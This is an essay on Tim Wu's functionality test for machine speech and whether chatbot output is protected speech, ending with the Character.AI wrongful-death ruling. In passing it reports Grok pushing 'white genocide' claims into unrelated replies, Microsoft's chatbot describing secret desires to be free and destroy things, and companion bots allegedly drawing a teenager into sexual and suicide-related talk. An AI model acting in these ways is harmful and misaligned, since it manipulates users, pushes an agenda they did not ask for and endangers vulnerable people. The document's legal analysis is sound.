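# Tim Wu's theory of machine speech and whether chatbot output is protected speech

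## Wu's 2013 test for when computer output counts as speech

In American law, machine speech means the words, signals and recommendations that computer programs produce. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to machine speech. Where it applies, a legislature that wants to regulate a program has to overcome a constitutional objection, and a person who sues the program's maker over an injury may have to as well. The disagreement began with search engines and now centers on chatbots, which run on large language models. These programs learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to compose replies to users.

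In *Machine Speech*, a 2013 article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, Columbia law professor Tim Wu argued that the First Amendment usually covers a program's output when the program carries somebody's ideas, but usually leaves it unprotected when the program performs a task.

The article predates today's chatbots and uses simpler examples, such as a car alarm, antilock brakes, driving directions, Google's search results, Amazon's book recommendations and a video-game villain that fires a missile at the player. In each, a computer follows a program, picks among alternatives and expresses the choice in a form a person can understand. Wu calls the result "algorithmic output".

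### Coverage and its four boundaries

A court that hears a First Amendment claim must decide whether the amendment applies to the communication at all, which scholars call coverage. If it does, the court must then decide whether the amendment blocks the law or lawsuit aimed at the communication, which they call protection. The amendment covers advertising, for example, but courts still uphold many advertising rules. Wu's test concerns coverage. If a program's output isn't covered, its maker has no First Amendment basis for arguing that a regulation goes too far.

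Wu finds four lines that mark where coverage stops: personhood, speech, motive and abridgement.

Wu's article discusses a case about a talking cat in connection with personhood. Carl and Elaine Miles had trained their cat, Blackie, to produce phrases such as "I love you", and they took donations from people who enjoyed the performance. The city of Augusta, Georgia (Wu's article mistakenly says Atlanta) wanted them to hold a business license. They sued and lost in the 11th Circuit's *Miles v. City Council of Augusta, Georgia* (1983). The judges said Blackie was not a person and "can clearly speak for himself", so they refused to hear any claim on his behalf.

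Wu takes the joke about Blackie seriously, because people have also trained computers to produce something like human speech, and computers are not human. But corporations are not human either, and the Supreme Court gives them strong speech rights, while it gives schoolchildren weaker rights than adults. The best explanation Wu can offer for this pattern is that courts look for expression that reflects intelligent choices. On that basis, computers have no speech rights of their own, "at least at this stage", a qualification that ties this part of the argument to what machines could do in 2013.

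Unlike programs, the people who make them have rights. Wu argues that whether they can claim a program's output as their own speech depends on how closely they are connected to it. Ernest Hemingway wrote *The Sun Also Rises* with a Royal typewriter, but Royal did not decide how the novel ended. Royal was therefore not a speaker, unlike a publisher that chooses which novels to print. Twitter, as it was then, resembled the typewriter company because its users were the speakers, and the firm neither identified with their posts nor took responsibility for them.

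Wu uses "speech" to mean the small set of communications that the First Amendment covers. Stoplights, dirty looks and contracts all convey information, but if the First Amendment covered everything that does, judges would have to treat every contract dispute as a free-speech case. Courts avoid this by sorting communications into categories. They exclude some, such as incitement and obscenity, as valueless, and others by declaring that no speech is taking place, often by calling the activity "conduct". They also declare certain media to be places where speech happens, and these declarations change over time. The Supreme Court treated film as a mere business in 1915 and as a medium of ideas in 1952. A federal court compared a video game to pinball in 1982, but the Supreme Court gave video games full coverage in 2011 because they had acquired characters, plots and dialogue. Wu concludes that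 technologies outside coverage today may be covered later.

Motive can override the other boundaries. Someone who burns down a rival's house communicates contempt but has no free-speech defense, while the First Amendment does apply when the state prosecutes a protester for burning a flag. Wu attributes the difference to a suspicion that prosecutors in the flag case are punishing an opinion. He calls motive the "trump card" because the First Amendment applies when the government's purpose is to suppress ideas (a censorial motive), even if the communication would otherwise fall outside it. Abridgement, the last of the four, requires that a law burden speech. Copyright law mostly escapes scrutiny on this ground because courts regard it as promoting expression. Wu finds this area of doctrine confusing and makes little use of it in the rest of his argument.

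### The functionality doctrine

The simplest account of what counts as speech comes from *Spence v. Washington*, a 1974 Supreme Court case about a student who hung an American flag upside down with a peace symbol taped to it. The Court treated the display as speech because the student meant to convey a particular message and viewers were likely to understand it. Some commentators, including Stuart Benjamin, would apply that idea to software. Benjamin's version requires a substantive message that a speaker chooses to send.

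Wu objects to Benjamin's test with the example of a car alarm. A modern alarm is a sophisticated program that uses sensor readings to "decide" when to sound, and its message is specific and understood by everyone within earshot. It therefore passes the test, which means the Constitution would protect "an electronic annoyance device". Political assassination would also pass, since it sends an unmistakable message. Wu grants that Benjamin accurately describes what the Supreme Court says about speech, but he argues that the test does not describe what courts do and that it leaves out function.

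Wu borrows the concept of functionality from intellectual property law. A car engine, viewed as sculpture, might qualify for copyright, but judges refuse to protect it because it was designed to power a car. *Functionality Screens*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, explains that an inventor must show substantial novelty in a costly examination to get a utility patent, whereas copyrights and trademarks are much easier to get and often last much longer. Without a rule against protecting function, a firm could use copyright or trademark to get patent-like protection without meeting the requirements for a patent.

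How judges tell function from expression is less clear, and Wu admits that the official definitions are circular. The most useful idea he finds comes from the copyright scholar Robert Denicola, who suggests looking at the process of creation. An engineer who must build the best possible engine has little room for art. Wu argues that, in the same way, a software designer whose main aim is to help a user do something will have little room to express ideas, and that any ideas "must bend to operations".

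In both fields, Wu worries about opportunistic lawyers who use a law for purposes it was never meant to serve. Truth on the Market's *Constitutional Dynamism* (2013), a reply to Wu, attributed this opportunism to the courts. It argued that judges had ruled out nearly every other constitutional ground for challenging economic regulation, so businesses with a grievance, including the Mileses, brought free-speech claims because only those could win. This may well explain why such claims multiply, but it gives no reason to think they deserve to succeed.

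Courts have never announced a functionality doctrine for the First Amendment, but Wu infers one from two groups of cases. The first group concerns conduits, which carry or transform information without choosing it or identifying with it. A telephone company has never been able to claim First Amendment rights in its customers' calls, but a cable operator can claim such rights because it selects its channels. When law schools objected to hosting military recruiters, the Supreme Court said in a 2006 case that a school does not speak when it hosts a job interview. Typewriter makers and couriers are also conduits. Conduits usually lack specific knowledge of what they handle and bear no legal responsibility for it.

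Treating the telephone company this way can be compatible with free expression. In a paper for Brookings, Wu described a second free speech tradition, which was strongest from the 1930s through the 1960s and centered on the common carriage rules that bound the telephone company. The tradition was a reaction to concentrated private power over communications.

The other group is communicative tools, where the information itself performs a task. The standard example is the aeronautical chart. When an error in a chart causes a plane crash, courts have let the victims sue the chart's maker as they would sue the maker of a faulty part. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, likened such charts to a compass and remarked that software which "fails to yield the result for which it was designed may be another" such tool. Wu connects charts with what philosophers call speech acts, utterances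 that do something by being uttered. For example, saying "kill" to a trained attack dog gives a command rather than an opinion, and accepting an offer creates a contract.

The evidence for this half of the doctrine is weaker than the examples suggest. Of the four chart decisions that Wu cites, three contain no First Amendment analysis, and in the fourth the judges declined to consider the argument because nobody had raised it in the lower court. The compass remark comes from a case about a book. Wu acknowledges that courts rarely give their reasons, and he calls the doctrine "de facto". But a pattern of silence is weaker authority than a holding, so a judge who is asked to decide the question remains free to rule differently.

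The two exclusions lead to a rule of thumb for telling communicative tools from speech products. A communicative tool mainly helps other people communicate or performs a task for its user. A speech product, such as a newspaper, blog post or video game, conveys its maker's ideas or consists of content someone consciously chose.

### Maps and search results

Wu discusses *Rosenberg v. Harwood* (2011), in which a woman said she had followed Google Maps walking directions onto a freeway, where a car hit her. Google argued, among other defenses, that its directions were protected speech. The Utah court ruled without reaching the constitutional question. Wu would have rejected the defense because the map existed to get the user from one place to another and had no bearing on her view of the world, and because directions are closer to commands than to ideas.

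Search results are a harder case because Google had already won a lawsuit over them. Search King, a firm that promised to raise its clients' positions in Google's results, sued after Google pushed those clients down. In 2003 a federal district court in Oklahoma held that the rankings were opinions and had full constitutional protection. Wu argues that calling a ranking an opinion does not settle whether it is protected speech, since a will also ranks the testator's relatives and friends, and an automatic transmission could be said to have an "opinion" about when to change gear.

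Google later commissioned a fuller argument from the law professor Eugene Volokh, who wrote it with Donald Falk. They compared the search engine to a newspaper because an editor picks the day's most important stories for the front page, much as Google picks the most relevant pages for a query. Wu replies that a newspaper selects and endorses everything it prints, and usually commissions it, so people talk about what *The Washington Post* said. Nobody who finds a website through Google remarks, "It was interesting what Google had to say about X." Google has also repeatedly claimed immunity from suits over the pages it links to by telling courts that it is not responsible for them. Wu thinks its main search is best described as a very powerful index. It also differs from speech in purpose, because a tool serves its user rather than trying to persuade him.

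Wu accepts that the First Amendment could still apply to search engines in several ways. Material that Google itself writes and endorses will sometimes be protected speech, and some of its specialized searches involve more deliberate selection than its general search. A law ordering Google to demote websites critical of Congress would immediately raise a First Amendment issue because its motive would be censorial. If a state made search engines block information it considered treasonous, the people whose speech was blocked could object, and so could users, who have a right to receive information (listeners' rights). Wu insists that relying on users' rights is more than a technicality, because the challenge must then show that the law burdens users, not just that it annoys the company.

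### The concierge passage

The last few pages of the article come closest to discussing chatbots. They cover what Wu calls automated concierges, programs that act as personal assistants and give recommendations or advice. His examples are Apple's "Genius" function, which built playlists from a listener's tastes, and Amazon's book suggestions. Wu then imagines that a concierge's advice led to an injury, and asks whether the First Amendment would come into a product-liability suit, which seeks to hold a maker responsible for harm from a defective product.

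Wu starts with human equivalents. A doctor who gives a patient a grossly mistaken diagnosis can be liable for malpractice, and courts decide such cases without mentioning free speech. A doctor who makes the same mistake in a book will probably have First Amendment protection against product-liability law. The cases Wu cites for this include *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the 1991 decision with the compass remark. It concerned a reference guide to finding and cooking mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit declined to extend liability to the ideas and expressions in a book. The guide is hard to distinguish from the charts, since people also buy it to perform a task. On Wu's account, it seems to be protected because a book is a medium courts already recognize. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* draws on the case to warn that developers who face broad liability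 for chatbot advice will restrict what their models can say.

Wu uses Justice Byron White's separate opinion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) to explain why the diagnosis and the book are treated differently. For White, the difference was a personal connection. Someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment in light of that client's own circumstances is practicing a profession, which the state may regulate. Without that connection, the state is regulating speech or publishing as such. Wu then asks again whether a concierge's output is like the diagnosis, or like a general book or instruction manual that happens to reach people one at a time because of the technology.

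Wu divides recommendation programs into two kinds. Some use only data that the user has already supplied, so their "recommendation" amounts to reminding her what she already wants. Wu considers these programs to be tools and thinks they are unlikely to get protection. But he can also imagine a restaurant guide that embodied its programmer's deeply held views, with a snobbish disregard for "New American" cooking and a preference for French cuisine above everything else. A user who asked it where to eat would get the opinions, "and indeed the prejudices", of the programmer. Wu predicts that such a guide is far more likely to count as a speech product. Coverage becomes more likely the more the programmer puts his own opinion into the program and tries to influence users, rather than merely telling them about themselves. Wu says that considerations of this kind should ultimately drive every case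 about algorithmic output.

Wu never returns to the injury. One can infer that a suit over a tool-like concierge would proceed as an ordinary product case, while the maker of an opinionated one could at least raise the First Amendment. But that inference is shaky, because the doctor comparison relies on White's distinction, which depends on whether the advice is personal, while Wu's closing rule depends on whose opinion the advice contains. A doctor making a diagnosis uses their own judgment and hopes to influence the patient, yet the diagnosis counts as functional. Wu does not say which criterion applies when a program gives someone forceful advice about their own life.

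### Wu's other statements on machine speech

A year before the article, Wu made the case more bluntly in a *New York Times* op-ed, "Free Speech for Computers?". Its opening, reproduced in Innovation Toronto's *Do machines speak?*, discusses a comparison between Google and the newspaper advice columnist Ann Landers. If both are answering questions, regulating Google looks like censoring Landers, and the First Amendment becomes "a formidable anti-regulatory tool" against antitrust and consumer protection law. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Speech?*, a post for the American Civil Liberties Union (Rottman, 2012), quotes Wu's reply that Socrates died for his views, whereas computer programs are "utilitarian instruments meant to serve us."

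The op-ed also offered a rule, which *Should Computers Receive First-Amendment Protections?* (Blackman, 2012) quoted in full. "Nonhuman or automated choices" should not get the full protection of the First Amendment and often should not count as speech at all, though the question is different where a human makes a specific choice about specific content. This rule depends on who or what made the choice. Wu's 2013 test instead depends mostly on what the output is for, and considers human choice mainly in its treatment of conduits.

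Wu's later writing touches on AI but does not return to the test. His 2019 essay "Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?" is about software taking over decisions from human adjudicators, especially in social media moderation, according to *Recovering Tech's Humanity*, a response to it. In July 2024 Wu wrote in *The New York Times* (reprinted in the Star Tribune) that the First Amendment was "spinning out of control". He was responding to *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had just treated social media platforms' choices about content as editorial. Wu objected that the Court was protecting "curation" even where no human judgment went into it, and that this weakened the state's old power to regulate common carriers. He expected the next fight to be over AI, writing, "I fear that the First Amendment will be extended to protect machine speech".

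Sullum (2024), in *A Law Professor's Beef With a First Amendment 'Spinning Out of Control'*, answered that humans write the algorithms, which embody choices about what users want, and that Wu would let the government decide which speech is valuable enough to tolerate. The point about value has some force against Wu's essay, where he complains that courts now protect nearly anything called speech "regardless of its value". It has less force against his 2013 test, under which useless opinions count as speech and useful charts don't, because the test depends on what a communication does.

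Wu does not appear to have applied the functionality test to chatbots in print. His 2025 book, *The Age of Extraction*, completes what Lawfare describes as a trilogy on the information platforms. The book is about economic power and discusses AI in that context. According to the summary on Brookings' podcast page for the book, the rise of AI adds to the platforms' existing influence over consumers.

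In a 2018 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Frank Pasquale cited Wu to support the view that free speech protections belong primarily to people, and only secondarily, if at all, to software and AI. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argued on different grounds that the output of systems like ChatGPT is not protected, because nobody with speech rights is communicating when they produce text.

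## How the test sorts chatbot output, and the objections to it

### Four outputs from one chatbot

Suppose a woman uses the same chatbot four times. She asks it how to walk from her hotel to a museum, has it draft an essay against a new stadium, asks it which party has the better immigration policy, and tells it to reorder printer ink, which it does by sending a purchase order to a shop. People call a chatbot that carries out tasks like this last one an agent. Wu's test gives different answers for the four outputs.

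The directions are the easiest case because Wu discussed nearly the same thing. Under his test, they are a communicative tool and nobody's speech. A chatbot's friendly phrasing makes no difference, since one of Wu's examples was a GPS device that talks.

The purchase order is also functional, but it is closer to the speech acts in Wu's article. Like accepting an offer, placing an order changes the legal position of the buyer and the shop. The order may well be the user's under contract law, but on this account it would not be anyone's speech under the First Amendment. A rule that agents must ask before spending more than $100 would raise no constitutional question.

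The essay is, or can become, the user's speech. Wu wrote that a program's users may hold speech rights in its output if the program helps them speak, as a typewriter does. Two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, took the same view in the Character.AI case. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) describes text written to a user's instructions as "primarily the expression of the user".

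The typewriter comparison is loose, though, because a typewriter leaves every word to the writer, while a chatbot told only to attack the stadium picks the arguments and the sentences. The draft has no obvious speaker until the user reads it and puts her name to it. Doing so gives her a better claim, because Wu distinguishes a publisher from an index by whether it adopts the information as its own.

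CDT and EFF stretch the user's authorship further than this. They discuss the journalist Kevin Roose, whose prompts led Microsoft's chatbot to describe secret desires to be free and to destroy things. They argue that the output reflected Roose's wish to create speech with a particular meaning. But Roose hadn't noticed giving any such instruction, and the result astonished him, so it is hard to see how he could have intended its message.

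The developer's actions determine whose speech the political answer is. CDT and EFF cite Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, which raised allegations of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to their brief, programmers had instructed it to emphasize that message. CDT and EFF also imagine a company that tells the people who rate its chatbot's draft answers to prefer those critical of abortion. Both cases resemble Wu's snobbish restaurant guide, so the output would be a speech product and the developer would be the speaker.

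Without tuning of this kind, the answer is a blend of patterns in the training text that perhaps nobody at the company chose or even saw, and the developer's claim is much weaker. It is weaker still if the chatbot infers the user's beliefs from her earlier messages and repeats them to her. Under Wu's rule, a program is more like a tool the more it "merely tells the user about himself", so a chatbot that echoes its users' views would have less coverage than one that doesn't adjust its answers to match them.

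Wu's rule of thumb is hard to apply here because it classifies software, and one system produced all four outputs. Most of the programs in his article do one main thing. A court could instead classify each output separately, which is compatible with Wu's view that material Google writes itself can be speech even though its general index is not. But a single reply can mix speech and non-speech. The walking directions, for example, might include a detour past "the only building downtown worth seeing". Some laws, such as a rule that developers must test a model before release, also apply to the whole model, and the article provides no way to decide which output's status should govern.

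Truth on the Market asked in 2013 whether, on Wu's account, more editing means more protection. For chatbots, deliberate tuning does have this awkward effect. A company that instructs its chatbot to campaign on some subject has a better First Amendment defense than one that tries to keep its chatbot neutral. This fits the First Amendment, which has always protected pamphleteers more than telephone companies. But Wu associates being a speaker with taking responsibility for the content, so a developer that claims its chatbot's political answers as its own would find it harder to disown a libel.

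### Whether the First Amendment excludes functional communication

One can extend Wu's theory into a much broader argument that the First Amendment never covers chatbot output, though Wu has not made this argument. It has three premises: the First Amendment excludes functional communication, chatbot output carries no person's ideas, and without a speaker there is no coverage. The first premise would be enough to exclude the directions and the purchase order, but excluding the essay and the political answer requires the other two.

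Most of the writers whose work bears on these premises were not responding to Wu. Benjamin's *Algorithms and Speech* (2013) appeared in the same law review volume as Wu's article, and Wu replied to it directly. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy chapter, cites both articles among the early legal discussions of the subject. But the CDT and EFF brief does not cite Wu, and neither do the two fullest defenses of coverage discussed below, one by Eugene Volokh and two co-authors and the other by Corbin Barthold, though Volokh and his co-authors cite the paper written for Google that Wu had attacked.

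Benjamin denies that function matters. Starting from what the Supreme Court has said about speech, Benjamin concludes that the First Amendment covers the many algorithmic decisions that involve substantive communications. The test, as Wu quotes it, also requires a listener who can recognize the message that the speaker chooses to send. Benjamin acknowledges that courts could adopt a narrower idea of speech but thinks that covering algorithms is too small a step to justify narrowing it. If courts do want limits, Benjamin suggests limiting coverage when editorial decisions are neither obvious nor disclosed to readers, or when laws single out speakers without regulating what they say.

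Benjamin thinks Google's results convey ideas such as "quality" and "usefulness", and Wu also replies that the designers of a coffeemaker hope to convey those too. This is a fair objection to the breadth of Benjamin's test. But the test may be narrower when applied to chatbots, which neither of them needed to consider in 2013. Google's engineers arguably choose a message about which pages are useful. When a language model composes a paragraph that no one at the company foresaw, it is much less clear that anyone chose to send it. Someone who accepts Benjamin's test and rejects Wu's could therefore still doubt that the developer is speaking.

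Little case law supports a functional exclusion, since the courts in the chart, Google Maps and malpractice cases did not rule on free speech. On contracts, Wu finds only one relevant Supreme Court decision, *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), and calls its discussion "hard to interpret" and dictum (a remark that does not bind later courts).

The courts' silence about the First Amendment is better evidence in some of these areas than in others. Courts decide contract disputes constantly, and if the First Amendment applied to ordinary orders and acceptances, someone would have won on that ground by now, so purchase orders seem safely outside its protection. The conclusion about directions rests on a handful of cases about charts, which a judge could easily decline to extend.

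Since Wu wrote, the law has changed most on personal advice. His article's comparison with a doctor relied on Justice White's 1985 view that the state may regulate personal professional advice. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court said that it had not recognized "professional speech" as a separate category. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) cites that decision to argue against state bills that would stop chatbots from giving legal or medical advice. Barthold concedes that states can still regulate professional conduct and that the line between conduct and speech is unclear. Even so, the argument that a chatbot's advice is functional because a doctor's is would be weaker today than in 2013.

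### Whether a chatbot carries anyone's ideas

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, has stated the second premise, that chatbot output isn't meant to communicate a person's thoughts.

CDT and EFF answer with an account of how people build chatbots. They begin with ELIZA, an early program by Joseph Weizenbaum that chose its replies by looking for keywords. If a user mentioned "my mother", ELIZA asked about other family members, while "my father" led it to ask about him and the user's relationship with him. Weizenbaum wrote these rules and built assumptions about families into them, but he could not have known everything ELIZA would say, because its replies often quoted the user.

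Modern developers' choices shape the output less directly. They select the training text and have employees label some of it. They also write a specification of how the model should behave. CDT and EFF quote OpenAI's 2025 version, which instructs its models not to give detailed steps for making weapons. Developers pay people to compare and rate draft answers, then use the ratings to adjust the model. They also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with the user's messages. CDT and EFF compare these choices to a cable operator's choice of channels, which counts as speech even though the operator does not control the content of each program.

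Barthold makes a similar argument and cites a 2024 incident in which Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People were angry at Google, Barthold argues, because they understood that Google's decisions had shaped the pictures. In Barthold's view, a human choice anywhere along the chain is enough, and the only remaining question is whether the end product is expressive.

That standard is too generous. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) lean toward coverage but worry that this argument "may prove too much", because a newspaper company influences what it publishes whenever it hires or fires someone, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect every such decision. They also cite Lawrence Lessig, who argues that when no individual programmed the substance of a text in advance, the text is not the speech of the people who made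 the algorithm, and Dan Burk, who compares AI output to shapes in clouds, in which people find meaning that nobody put there. Volokh and colleagues think Burk's comparison goes too far, because developers design these models to produce text that people understand, but they conclude that the developer's claim is hard to settle for output nobody could predict.

Salib rejects the developer's claim entirely because he thinks nobody with speech rights is communicating. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, whom Salib cites as opponents, argued that the distance between a bot's creator and its words should not affect First Amendment coverage. Salib also warns that protecting AI output could have dire consequences, since legislators are already proposing safety rules for the next generation of systems. Those consequences make the question important but don't help decide who is speaking.

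Both sides also claim support from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 limiting how large social media platforms could moderate users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of situations the laws would cover. To guide those courts, the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it decides which posts to include in a feed, which to exclude and how to arrange them. Barthold admits that this explanation was not strictly necessary to the ruling, but notes that a majority of the justices joined it.

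EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* points out that the majority in the NetChoice cases needed Justice Amy Coney Barrett's vote. Barrett also wrote separately about cases the Court had not decided. In a passage quoted on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, she imagined a platform whose owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove "hateful" posts. If a language model determines what is hateful, she asked, has a human being made an expressive choice? Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, raised a similar doubt and observed that newspaper editors "are real human beings". Four justices have questioned whether automated choices are expressive, but none of them was discussing text that a chatbot writes.

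Barrett also mentioned an algorithm that shows each user "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like" and suggested that the First Amendment might apply differently to it. This is close to Wu's distinction between a program that reflects the user's tastes and one that promotes the programmer's. Barrett based her suggestion on the Court's decisions on editing, chiefly *Hurley* (1995), in which the organizers of a Boston St. Patrick's Day parade won the right to exclude a gay, lesbian and bisexual group.

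Barthold reads *Hurley* the other way, arguing that the parade organizers, who let almost anyone march, would have had the same protection if they had excluded nobody. Barthold also thinks a requirement of human choice is unworkable. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land. An editor might run an opinion piece on a gut feeling, as a favor or after flipping a coin, and judges should not have to determine the reason.

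These examples show that a speaker needn't plan every detail, but not that a developer speaks through every reply. Pollock saw the finished canvas before exhibiting it, and the editor who flipped a coin still printed the piece in the newspaper. The groups in the parade had messages of their own before the organizers combined them. A developer typically never sees the reply, and no earlier author wrote it. Wu's test works better here than a bare requirement of human choice, because a court can decide whether anyone selected the content and identifies with it without knowing how the editor made up his mind.

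The premise that chatbot output carries no person's ideas is therefore not always true. It is false in the Grok example, where people chose a specific message, and probably false on topics where a developer has written the answer it wants. It is much more plausible for the large remainder of chatbot output.

### Whether coverage needs a speaker

Volokh and colleagues think the question about developers may not matter, because the strongest argument for coverage concerns the people who read the output. They note that the First Amendment protects "speech" and that the Supreme Court has often recognized a right to receive it.

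The clearest precedent for Volokh and colleagues is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law told the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who was expecting a copy of the *Peking Review*, sued and won. The Court relied on his rights as the addressee, and Justice William Brennan wrote that it did not need to decide whether a foreign government had any right to send the material. In *Virginia Pharmacy* (1976), the Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices, largely because consumers had an interest in knowing them. Volokh and colleagues add that a state could not ban Aristotle's works, even though the dead have no constitutional rights. They argue that readers' interests can protect a chatbot's words in the same way.

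*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the argument from listeners' rights perhaps the most compelling one for protection, but objects that someone who hears a tree fall does not turn the crash into speech. Listeners have a right to receive speech, so the output must already be speech, which the paper says requires intention. The objection identifies a real difference, since people wrote the *Peking Review* and Aristotle wrote the *Politics*, and none of the leading cases involved text without a human author. Volokh and colleagues reply that the right rests on the value of the communication to the listener. A reader can weigh an argument about immigration without knowing where it came from, whereas the sound of a falling tree contains no argument to weigh. Their position reasonably extends *Lamont* beyond what the case decided.

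Even if the argument from listeners' rights succeeds, it does not extend First Amendment coverage to functional output. Pilots read aeronautical charts, and everyone on the street hears a car alarm. If having an audience were enough for coverage, every suit over a faulty chart would raise a First Amendment question, and courts have not treated those suits that way. The argument helps most with a chatbot's political answers, including untuned answers that are not the speech of anyone on the developer's side.

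Under Wu's account, the First Amendment would apply to the most alarming laws imagined in the literature, because he allows challenges to laws that burden users and because of the rule about censorial motive. Barthold imagines a president who requires chatbots to agree that the 2020 election was stolen. CDT and EFF imagine a state that forbids chatbots to write wedding vows for same-sex couples. Neither example is therefore a reason to reject Wu's account.

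The real disagreement is over laws with no such motive, especially liability for injuries. A developer held liable because its chatbot directed someone onto a freeway may withdraw useful answers along with bad directions, so the judgment could burden users too, even though none of them wants bad directions. Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made a bookseller criminally liable for an obscene book whether or not he knew what was in it. It did so because he would have stocked fewer books of every kind, and his burden "would become the public's burden". By that reasoning, making developers pay for every harmful reply, however careful they had been, could count as a burden on users, which is what Wu's theory requires. A rule that reached only careless developers would give them less reason to withdraw good answers, so *Smith*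 supports the objection less well in that case.

A finding that a law burdens users would establish only that the First Amendment applies. CDT and EFF say that recognizing chatbot output as speech would neither settle how strictly courts should review a law nor rule out all liability arising from chatbots. Volokh and colleagues suggest that some disclosure rules may survive, because an argument based on the value of information to listeners fits well with giving them more of it.

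## The Character.AI wrongful-death case

The dispute over injuries reached a court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, apparently the first case on whether a companion chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia filed it in October 2024, after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose "Characters" play fictional people, celebrities and professionals.

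Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the facts in her *Order* (2025), issued on May 21. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the suit, and at that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Garcia alleged that Sewell started using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly with Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, often romantically or sexually. He became withdrawn and quit a school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. He died in February 2024.

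Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had built a chatbot model at Google, which declined to release it, citing its safety policies. They left to start the company, and Google later supplied it with computing power, licensed its model and rehired them. Garcia claimed that the app was a defective product without adequate warnings, that the company had been negligent and deceived users, and that it had profited unjustly from Sewell's subscription and data. She also claimed wrongful death and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She accused Google of making a component of the product and of aiding the company's wrongdoing.

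### The arguments on each side

The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects listeners' right to receive speech "regardless of its source", in a reply quoted in MLex's *Character.ai, Google files replies to dismiss US case over teen suicide* (2025). They compared Characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games and to people on social media. They said the changes Garcia wanted, such as stopping Characters from seeming like real people or telling personal anecdotes, would restrict millions of users' conversations.

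The company did not claim to be the speaker. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman suggests this was because a company that calls itself the publisher of its chatbot's words would find it harder to deny being the publisher in a defamation suit. He thinks the company gave up some of its best arguments by making this choice. He is also uncomfortable with celebrating a listener's right to receive content when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and used it to harm himself.

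Garcia's lawyers replied that the company could not assert its users' rights and that the output was not speech because no human intention lay behind it. Bomboy (2025), in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, quotes their argument that language models "have no intentions in the sense that humans do". According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), they also argued that even if the output was speech, the First Amendment would not protect harmful output of this kind.

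They also cited the case of Blackie the talking cat to argue against attributing speech to "a non-person entity". The company dismissed that precedent as "three cursory sentences in a humorous footnote about a supposedly talking cat" and pointed out that it did not address listeners' rights. The company's argument was stronger, because Blackie's owners had tried to assert the cat's rights, whereas the company was asserting the rights of human users.

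According to Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, three youth organizations supporting Garcia argued that the First Amendment, like copyright law, should not protect works without a human author. Wu also borrowed from copyright, but he used its rule against protecting function, not its requirement of an author. The youth groups' analogy is a weak answer to listeners' rights, because the government can't stop people from reading works that nobody holds a copyright in, such as *Hamlet*.

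### What Judge Conway decided

Conway agreed with the company that it could assert its users' rights. Litigants normally cannot rely on other people's rights, but the Supreme Court has made exceptions for sellers and others in similar positions. For example, it let a beer vendor challenge a law on behalf of the young men who could not buy its beer. Conway treated the company like the vendor because Garcia's suit would restrict the distribution of the app.

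The users' right would matter only if the output was speech, and Conway was not persuaded that it was. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." The company had to explain how chatbots resemble video games in the respects that matter, such as communicating ideas, and not just observe that they do.

Garcia's lawyers had taken their intent requirement from cases about flags. Conway agreed with the company that those cases supply a test for conduct, not for words. But courts use that test to decide whether conduct is enough like speech to deserve coverage, so she inferred that speech itself must be expressive.

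Conway used Justice Barrett's concurrence in the NetChoice cases to decide whether Character.AI's output was expressive. "At this stage of the litigation", she thought the output "more akin" to the work of the AI moderation tool Barrett described than to that of an algorithm carrying out its owners' decision to exclude a message. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

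This reasoning is thin. Barrett left her question open, and Conway did not explain why a program that writes dialogue resembles one that removes posts. Conway also did not discuss how the company's training and instructions shape what Characters say.

Conway ruled more firmly on product liability. Courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products, and they disagree about apps. She followed a Florida trial court that had let someone hit by a Lyft driver sue over an app that allegedly distracted the driver. Garcia complained both about what the Characters said about sex and suicide and about the app's design: it did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting mechanisms, gave Characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the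 app". She reasoned that the alleged defects made the conversations possible, even though the conversations themselves may have done the harm.

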